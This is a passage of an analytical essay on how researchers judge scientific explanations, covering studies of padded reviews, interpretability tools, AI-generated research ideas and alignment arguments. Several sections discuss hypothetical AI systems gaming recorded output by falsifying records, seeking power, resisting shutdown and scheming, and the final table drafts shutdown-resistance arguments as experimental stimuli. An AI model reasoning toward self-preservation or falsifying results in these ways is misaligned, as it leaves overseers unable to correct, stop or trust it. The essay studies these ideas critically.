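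The credibility ratings favour the researchers' interpretation. Relative to bare generalisations, psychologists rated past-tense conclusions 0.11 points more credible than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.24 points more credible. Readers swayed by confident language would be unlikely to find the more modest version more believable.

It is less clear which kind of training matters. Peters and colleagues credit expertise in the relevant field, because only psychologists and biomedical researchers differed significantly from laypeople on bare generalisations. But there were only 20 other scientists, and they gave ratings close to the psychologists' and responded to the past tense nearly as strongly. The group of humanities scholars and other experts did look different, although it had only 19 people. The results therefore fit a general benefit of scientific training at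 least as well as a benefit confined to one's own field. Comparing psychologists' ratings of psychology with their ratings of medicine would be a better test.

Of the 192 laypeople, 179 had a bachelor's degree, so an undergraduate education doesn't seem to produce the same caution.

The scientists may not apply this caution in their own papers. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant result, 114 of the 240 experts chose "this study suggests" and only seven chose a bare generalisation. Yet scientists often publish bare generalisations. Limited space in journals may encourage this, but Peters and colleagues also suggest that scientists generalise too far without noticing, or assume readers will supply the missing qualifications.

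## How machine learning researchers judge explanations and proposals in their own field

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized four habits that seemed to be spreading in their field's papers, and took several of the examples from their own work. The habits were presenting speculation as explanation, using mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, choosing technical terms with misleading everyday meanings, and making several changes to a system at once, then crediting the wrong one for an improvement.

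All four habits could make a paper more convincing without making it better. A few experiments now offer evidence on whether they persuade readers trained in machine learning.

### Speculation, names and equations

Batch normalisation is a popular technique that rescales the signals passing between the layers of a neural network during training. The researchers who introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which is roughly the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that those researchers never defined how to measure this shift, which makes the explanation hard to check. They add that later work suggests it may be wrong. Other researchers repeated the explanation anyway, and one paper called the problem "well-known".

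This explanation differs from the circular ones in the psychology experiments because changing inputs could slow a network's learning. A reader has to ask whether anyone has measured the cause, since asking how it leads to the effect won't reveal the fault. Knowing the vocabulary doesn't tell her whether anyone has measured it.

Names can mislead in a similar way. Researchers have called one task "reading comprehension" and one technique "curiosity". One team found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions in a popular reading comprehension test, and that only 2% required several sentences. Someone who works with that test would know this, but a roboticist who hears that a model has set a record in reading comprehension might not.

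An experienced postdoc once told Lipton, then a PhD student, that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the paper mainly addressed. The theorem's proof later turned out to be wrong. Reviewers evidently missed the error, though that doesn't show that the theorem impressed them.

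These examples are better evidence of how researchers write than of how readers react, and Lipton and Steinhardt chose them to start a discussion. A simple, direct test of suggestive names would have researchers read about the same technique, called either "curiosity" or "prediction-error bonus", and then rate how well it explains a system's behaviour. The experiments below measure the related effects of padding, numbers, charts and mathematical complexity.

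### Padding

The closest study here to an allure experiment on machine learning researchers used peer reviews instead of explanations. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took one review of each of ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They lengthened the reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without improving them, for example by repeating the review's summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

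They then asked 458 people who had reviewed for the conference, or overseen other reviewers, to rate either a short or a padded version of a review, chosen at random. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale.

This is an allure effect with different padding, and it occurred among people judging a kind of document they write themselves. The neuroscientists in the 2008 experiment did the opposite and rated good explanations lower when they included an irrelevant sentence. The type of padding may explain the difference. A neuroscientist can object to a claim about frontal-lobe circuitry, but a repeated summary is accurate though unnecessary, and knowing more about machine learning would hardly help anyone notice it.

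Padding raised ratings of coverage the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. A hurried reader could easily mistake a long review for a thorough one, but padding also raised ratings of how well the reviewer had understood the paper, by 0.25 points. People who had overseen reviewers seemed a little less susceptible than ordinary reviewers (0.39 points against 0.58 overall), although the difference could easily be chance. No laypeople took part, so the experiment can't show whether training had made these readers more or less susceptible.

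### Bare numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without training in AI. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, the effort to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable.) The trained group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course. The other group was 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming but were similar in age and education level.

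All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain English, and another announced each move, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed.

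The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The groups differed more over the other two, as the table shows.

| Quality | Preference of AI students | Preference of people without AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Announcements | Announcements |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Confidence in the robot | Neither | Announcements |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Neither | Announcements |
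| Intelligence | Numbers | Neither |

All three robots ran the same algorithm. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but considered the robot that displayed the numbers more intelligent. One student said that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Some untrained participants also took their own confusion as a sign of a robot's intelligence, including one who wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

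The students' preference was partly reasonable. The numbers determined the robot's moves, as a few students worked out, whereas an announcement told viewers only what they could already see. But students also expected to use the numbers to diagnose the robot's failures, and the numbers couldn't show why the robot had come to value one action over another.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the AI students were more likely to trust numbers too much, but the evidence is mixed. The students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the numerical robot higher for confidence, and 2.7 times the odds for a second chance. For intelligence, where the students' mistake was clearest, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

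The result also seems to conflict with Eriksson's experiment, in which people with technical degrees were not swayed by a meaningless equation added to abstracts. But his equation had nothing to do with the abstracts, while numbers produced by an AI system usually mean something. Students who have learned this, but not yet how to check what the numbers mean in a particular case, may trust them more than laypeople would. That would fit the evidence on short courses in neuroscience. However, a study of undergraduates can't show how experienced researchers would respond.

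### Charts of how a model works

Working data scientists have made similar mistakes with software designed to help them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reported two studies of interpretability tools, which chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of these tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions spike at 38. Only four of the 11 found this suspicious. One of the others said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

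The participants did better when a question pointed towards the problem. Ten of them doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work well. But they could find four of the faults only by questioning the data or the charts, and they made just 11 of a possible 44 discoveries of those faults. Even so, their average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

The second study was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs look the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, so the presence of a chart alone didn't satisfy them. Yet they were about as willing as the others to deploy the model, and no more likely to express suspicion. Across both groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying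 it. For each type of chart, at most 6% could accurately say what the scores represented.

More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model, which is some evidence that experience protects. The relationship was weak, though. Experience had a correlation of −0.27 with confidence in the model, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The analysis also combined people who saw real charts with people who saw rearranged ones, so it doesn't show whether experience helped anyone notice the rearrangement. Experienced people may just have been stricter. (Strictness was the right response here, since everyone was looking at a model built on faulty data.)

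In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a control group that had no interpretability tool. They asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. People with charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, didn't solve the problem.

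The questions were similar to this one: what is the smallest change that would make a model predict that a particular passenger on the Titanic died? Raising a first-class passenger's age from 37 to 70 wouldn't change the prediction, because the model gives so much weight to travelling first class. It sounds right, though, because older passengers were less likely to survive. The control group had to work out an answer, while the others could find a plausible one in a chart and stop. This is what we would expect if, as Keil suggested, people take the feeling of understanding as a sign that they know enough.

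This time, experience with machine learning showed no sign of protecting people. Those who answered accurately tended to feel less confident and more sceptical. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main result, but they give little support to the benefit of experience seen in the 2020 survey.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) had a more encouraging result. Most of its ten practitioners successfully used a different explanation tool to answer questions, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. This shows that practitioners can use such tools well, but the sample is too small to show how often they do. People in all these studies were also using software, not judging a colleague's work, which researchers may approach more critically.

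### Proposals before and after the experiment

Researchers often have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, such as when deciding what to fund or work on next. A two-stage study tested how well they do this. The first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write or review research ideas. The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from people and which from a language model. They rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

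In the second stage, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea. They chose their topics but received their ideas at random, 19 from people and 24 from the model. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Fifty-eight researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores for the 43 ideas on a scale of 1 to 10.

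| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as finished papers | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, as finished papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas started with higher scores on every measure but lost between one and two points on each, significantly more than the human ideas did. The model's ideas ended with lower scores than the human ones, but with only 43 ideas the final difference could be due to chance.

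The people who ran the experiments probably didn't spoil the model's ideas. They changed only experimental details, and made about three changes per idea whether it came from a person or the model. The main difference was that they replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six of the model's proposals, to save time and money. One of these had excited a reviewer because it included an analysis with native speakers of various languages. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

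Reviewers also find more to criticize in finished papers than in proposals. They complained about weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had hardly mentioned when judging the proposals. But human ideas went through the same scrutiny, and their scores mostly stayed the same.

The reviewers often seem to have given the proposals the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Lay readers do something similar when they assume that a technical term fills the gap in a circular explanation. Nobody had run the proposed experiments, so even the best-informed reviewer had to guess how they would turn out. The guesses were about right on average for human ideas but too generous for the model's.

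It isn't clear what made the model's proposals look better than they were. Their novelty scores fell even though running an experiment doesn't change whether someone has had the idea before. The reviewers of the finished papers may have recognised earlier work that the first reviewers missed, or disappointing results may have made them rate everything about a project lower, including its novelty. Researchers would have to vary the wording of the same proposal to find out whether fluent writing or technical vocabulary raised the first scores.

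The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the model that wrote them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024. The study is therefore a poor guide to what AI can propose now. It is more informative about the readers, whose scores for a proposal were in most cases only weakly related to the scores for the finished paper. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) likewise concludes from the study that judging ideas without carrying them out is subjective even for experts.

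### Choosing the better of two methods

Novelty and excitement are partly matters of taste, but Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts on a question with a right answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they described two methods that a published paper had compared and asked which had done better on most of the tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

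Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. If all five had tossed coins, each would have agreed with the majority about 69% of the time, and over 45 pairs the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experts seem to have shared some preferences that didn't help them find the better method.

One of these may have been a preference for mathematics. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost, and report that the complexity often misled the experts. Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring the effect that Lipton's postdoc described. But because the complex method lost in every selected pair, any preference for complexity looks like a mistake. The preference is sensible if complex methods usually win, so a fair test would also need pairs in which they won.

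The 45 pairs were also unusually hard. A language model that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons was right on 77% of the full set but only 64% of these 45. With so few pairs, the experts' true success rate could be from about 35% to 63%. They might do better on ordinary pairs, or with more than nine minutes.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the task to 11,488 pairs and to predictions about particular tests. It assumes that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about such results. Wen and colleagues' experiment doesn't support this assumption, but it is too small to refute it.

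### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

Specialists have also rejected AI-written research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the underlying model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

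One question was how to detect when a model's new data differ from its training data. The agent tried six signals based on the model's internal workings, found that none was good enough, and argued that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Any careful reader could have objected to that step, but other objections required detailed knowledge of the problem. Nguyen recognised that the agent had repeated one earlier team's work and covered only a fraction of another's. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, about the personas that language models adopt, noticed that the agent's preferred approach had no advantage in a fair comparison. The original authors had also started with ideas like the agents', which presumably helped them tell a failed first attempt from a dead end.

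An ordinary reviewer has a few hours and may not know the topic well. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to check every line. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The agents also consulted automated reviewers, which flagged many of the same faults as the original authors, including the hand-picked data and the conclusion drawn from six failures. But the automated reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One tool recommended accepting early drafts. The original authors, by contrast, recognized which faults were fatal.

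However, the agents' papers may not have been very tempting to believe, because Nguyen and Africa found the writing hard to follow. They also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Researchers' interests can affect their judgement. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, for example, authors rated reviews that rejected their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that accepted them. Still, Nguyen and Africa were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found some minor results interesting.

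A reader may not need months of work on a question to see through a weak project. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers of the finished papers spent less than an hour on each and scored the model's ideas much lower than reviewers of the proposals had. The reviewers of the papers had experimental results. Nguyen and Africa had results too, so their rejections don't show how much their special knowledge contributed.

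Two rejections of two bad papers also can't show that these specialists distinguish good work from bad. To show that, they would need to judge several anonymous papers on the question they study, some sound and others merely well written. Other machine learning researchers could judge the same papers for comparison. If the specialists did better, general training in machine learning couldn't explain the difference, because both groups have that training.

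## How machine learning researchers judge alignment arguments

An alignment argument may look in-field to a machine learning researcher because it concerns the systems she builds, but her training covers only parts of it. Take a common argument that AI systems may seek power, applied to a system trained to raise a warehouse's output:

1. Companies will build capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training may give a system a goal that nobody intended. The warehouse system may learn to raise the output on record, which it could also do by falsifying the records.
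3. Money, machines and staying switched on would help the system with either goal, and with almost any other.
4. The system may therefore try to acquire money and machines and to prevent its own shutdown.
5. People may not notice in time, or may be unable to stop it.

Alignment researchers call the third claim "instrumental convergence" because the same means serve very different goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a fuller version of the case for existential risk, which also starts from the claim that advanced systems are likely to have goals. The table shows what kind of claim each step is.

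| Claim | Kind of claim | Training that helps a reader check it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build capable systems with goals | Forecast, plus a conceptual claim about what counts as a goal | Forecasting, economics, philosophy |
| Training may produce unintended goals | Empirical claim about training | Machine learning |
| Resources help with almost any goal | Conceptual claim, with mathematical versions | Philosophy, decision theory; reinforcement learning theory for the mathematics |
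| Such systems may seek resources | Part conceptual, part empirical claim about training | Philosophy and machine learning together |
| People may fail to stop them | Forecast | Security, political science, forecasting |

Expertise in machine learning helps most in judging the claim about unintended goals, because a researcher can train a small system on recorded output, give it access to the records and see what it does. She has no such advantage in judging the claim that resources help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports the part of that claim about shutdown with a point anyone can check, which is that an agent has some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none afterwards.

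Readers can easily miss the step from claiming that something would help an AI system to claiming that the system may try to get it. A chess program would win more games if somebody removed its opponent's queen, but a program that considers only legal moves never tries to arrange this. Whether a trained system would pursue something useful depends on what it has learned to consider. A reader therefore needs to follow arguments carefully to notice the step, and to know about training to judge it.

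Nobody has had the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein required for trustworthy intuitions about the final forecast.

Some terms also have different meanings in machine learning and in alignment arguments. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports Garfinkel's view that the classic arguments often rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as goals and general intelligence. In machine learning, a goal or objective is often just the quantity that a training algorithm improves, while in these arguments it is something the system itself tries to bring about. A researcher who misses the difference could accept or dismiss the argument too easily.

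### A theorem about keeping options open

The mathematical version of instrumental convergence is closer to a machine learning researcher's training. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many simple environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals. The proof uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards. The model has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy chooses an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

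They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for starting there, which the agent can't influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward of 1 is worth if it comes one step later. The fraction turns the total into an average per step, and the formula averages over many ways of assigning rewards to states.

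If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on and settle permanently into state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. With 99 alternatives instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

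Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting. They take any set of rewards, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count the arrangements that favour each choice. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states reachable. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will therefore avoid dying immediately under most arrangements, though few of them resemble the real score.

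A reinforcement learning theorist can check every line of the proof, but she also has to ask whether its assumptions fit the warehouse. The model has a finite number of states, the agent can see exactly which one it is in, and its policy is optimal. The count also treats every arrangement of rewards alike, including absurd ones, whereas engineers choose rewards for a reason. Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to apply more widely. (Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind.)

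The paper also defines "power" more broadly than the word suggests. A robot that walks past a vase without breaking it counts as seeking power, because a broken vase would leave it with fewer options. The researchers didn't establish when agents that seek power in this sense would take it from others. The action that leads to more power also isn't always the best one. In one of their small environments, it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

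### Optimal policies and trained networks

The biggest problem with the step from "would help" to "may try" is the assumption of optimality. In reinforcement learning, a network acts, and an algorithm computes a reward and adjusts the network to make whatever earned the reward more likely. The trained network may have learned useful habits without ever representing the reward or aiming at it.

Turner made this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of an AI system that could seize the button controlling its own reward. A reward-maximizing policy would press the button, but a trained network would not obviously do so if training had never reinforced any thought of getting reward that way.

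A network can also fail to find options that the theorem counts. An appendix to the paper describes an agent with an enormous number of actions, two of which lead to states that it can't otherwise reach. The agent would almost certainly never discover those two actions by trial and error, but the standard definition of power still counts its ability to reach those states.

Turner at first defended studying optimal policies as a simpler problem to solve before the realistic one, but later accepted a critic's view that this work had been misguided. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) blamed the mistake on the idea that trained systems maximise reward: "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems."

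He had also come to think that the field's vocabulary was part of the problem. His essay *Danger of suggestive terminology* lists "reward", "agents", "optimal" and "power-seeking" among the terms that can distort people's thinking. For instance, "reward" suggests something the system finds attractive, when it is only a number that controls how training changes the network. The essay quotes an old warning that AI programmers who call a program's main loop "understand" are assuming what they have yet to show, and should call it something like "G0034" until they have shown it.

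Some people think the words do less harm. In a discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner's post on the same subject, one commenter defended an alignment researcher whom Turner had accused of relying on the word "reward", saying she used it reasonably carefully.

These warnings don't refute the theorem. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the requirement of optimality and covers a range of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience. Its result depends on a decision-maker being "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal or some other setting can redirect its choices. A reader would still need evidence that a particular training process is retargetable, and that the settings engineers choose resemble the ones counted in the theorem.

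Turner's experience is the most direct evidence here that familiar vocabulary can mislead a trained reader. He studied reinforcement learning theory for his doctorate and says he still confused what training rewards with what a trained system pursues. But this is one person's account, and the same training helped him find the mistake.

Other experts have also struggled with the conceptual step. In 2019 Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, debated instrumental convergence online with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complained that they were talking past each other and should have asked how likely seeking power was to be optimal. That question relies on the notion of optimality that he later thought misleading.

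### Texts that researchers liked

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns had 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine learning conferences rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers used seven-point scales to say how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their overall order of preference was:

1. Jacob Steinhardt's posts "More Is Different for AI"
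2. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about AI
3. An essay by Sam Bowman urging language researchers to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. A talk by Paul Christiano on current work in alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

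Steinhardt's posts ranked first for liking, informativeness and agreement. Carlsmith's talk on the argument about power ranked last for liking and informativeness, and tied with Cotra's essay for last on agreement. Gates concluded that the researchers preferred technical material by and for people like themselves to more philosophical material. In written comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation.

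The researchers may have sensibly preferred claims they knew how to check, or technical writing may have made weak claims more attractive to them. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because the texts differed in content as well as style. Commenters on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates's post about the study, pointed out that Steinhardt's series says little about catastrophic risk. The researchers may have agreed with it because agreeing required them to believe less.

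Another commenter suspected that they were responding to the authors' status and proposed swapping the names on the texts. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but noted that the talk in second place had done well although its speaker wasn't an AI researcher. Participants knew that Gates had given that talk and was going to pay them, which may have made them more polite about it. (Gates doubted this, because they were quite willing to criticise.)

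None of the three scales measured whether a text had changed anyone's mind. A researcher might enjoy a technical post without changing her views, or dislike a philosophical talk and later find that she couldn't answer its argument.

### Familiarity and concern

If researchers dismiss alignment arguments because they don't know them, those who know the arguments better should worry more about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning and found a weak correlation in that direction. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23 (95% confidence interval about −0.40 to −0.05),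 so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The detailed results don't support the abstract, which gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.) Even so, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, so some people evidently accept a form of the idea without knowing its name.

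A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship, and their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven replied. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored about two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with the term, the difference between the groups would alone produce a correlation of about −0.15, leaving only a slight relationship among ordinary machine learning researchers.

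The correlation also does not establish whether reading about alignment makes people worry or worry leads people to read about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety considerations.

Field's survey included a better test of that claim. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, by Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk or human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant.

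Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short excerpt may also have much less effect than years of reading.

In some of the written objections, technical readers checked an inference. One objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, pointing out that extending Moore's law the same way would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Other readers made conceptual claims in technical language. One wrote that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Whether that is true depends on what counts as an objective, and someone can know how to train a language model without having worked that out.

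### Small changes in the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey, run in late 2023, gave randomly chosen groups different wordings of some questions, so it comes closer to an experiment on allure.

The largest difference was in forecasts of when machines would surpass people at everything. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task ought to be able to do every job.

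The questions also differed in other ways, however. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's work may have made full automation seem further off.

A cleaner comparison varied the form of the answer. Some researchers were given a probability and named the year by which machines would be that likely to do every task. Their answers put a 50% chance about 17 years away. Others were given a year and estimated the probability, which put a 50% chance about 34 years away.

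The questions about extinction are more relevant to alignment arguments. The table shows the mean and median probabilities for three versions of the question, each given to a different group. "Extinction" here includes a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Event | People | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| AI advances cause human extinction within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
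| Human inability to control advanced AI causes human extinction | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet researchers rated it 3.2 percentage points more likely on average (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 5.5). A smaller survey in 2022 produced the same pattern.

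Naming a cause seems to have made extinction more believable, even though the extra condition could only make it less likely. This resembles an allure effect, and it occurred among experts. But the added words were relevant, and may have reminded researchers of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the estimate for AI advances in general was too low. The difference is also small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Without an untrained comparison group, the result can't show whether expertise made anyone more or less susceptible.

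Researchers were more cautious about power. They judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Most (82%) thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median researcher considered less likely than not. The survey didn't collect their reasons. They may have noticed that a resource can be useful to a system without the system trying to get it, or thought that safeguards would work.

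The forecasts give some reason to doubt that machine learning expertise covers the predictive steps of the argument. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for when machines would surpass people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The surveys also predate today's AI agents, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### What agreement and disagreement can't show

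In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers thought that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field suggests that scepticism about those risks may come from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Both explanations attribute an opinion to missing knowledge, and both could be right about some people, but we can't tell which people from their opinions alone.

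A researcher's opinion of the argument about power doesn't show whether she relied on her expertise. She might reject it because she knows that trained networks are not optimal policies or because she dislikes philosophy, and she might accept it because she has seen systems learn unintended goals or because the theorem impressed her. In the neuroscience experiments, the experimenters could compare ratings of the same explanation with and without an irrelevant sentence, and they knew which explanations were circular. Surveys of opinion on AI risk have neither advantage, and nobody can yet check the argument's conclusion against the outcome.

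Technical knowledge can expose a bad argument. Some people have argued that training will probably produce "schemers", systems that hide their real goals, because more kinds of goals are compatible with scheming than with good behaviour. Turner repeats an objection based on a basic fact about neural networks. Almost every function that fits 992 examples of four-digit addition gives wrong answers to the other 100 million or so problems. By the same reasoning, a network trained on those examples should fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

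A philosopher could see that counting possibilities doesn't show which one will occur, but she might not know that neural networks provide a striking counterexample. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has defended counting arguments, replied that his versions counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them usefully. Most philosophers don't know enough machine learning to judge that exchange.

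The objection refutes one argument for scheming but doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. A researcher who has just refuted a technical premise may feel that she has refuted the conclusion as well. Her familiarity with terms like "reward" or "objective" could also make her too confident in either direction, since sceptics and believers can both hide conceptual gaps behind technical terms. The studies of interpretability tools found that people can work in machine learning and still overestimate how well they understand what they are shown.

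Money and careers can also influence researchers, giving those paid to build AI a reason to doubt that it is dangerous and those with grants to study the danger a reason to believe in it. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that others overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 out of 5), but there were only about 14 industry respondents. They were also slightly less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time, which is not what we would expect if self-interest drove their answers.

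A motive of this kind differs from explanatory allure because it would affect a researcher's ratings of plainly worded and impressive arguments alike. If it shifts both ratings by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. It could still distort the difference if she forgives padding only in arguments whose conclusions suit her, so an experiment should include arguments on both sides.

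### Adding irrelevant machine learning to an argument

None of the studies above added irrelevant technical detail to an alignment argument while leaving the reasoning unchanged. An experiment could do this with short arguments such as these two about the warehouse system.

| | Argument with a reason | Circular argument |
|---|---|---|
| **The system will resist shutdown** | It plans ahead to raise output, and it can't raise output after shutdown. | It tends to act in ways that keep people from turning it off. |
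| **The system will accept shutdown** | Training never rewarded it for plans about its own shutdown, so it hasn't learned to make any. | It tends to go along with people who want to turn it off. |

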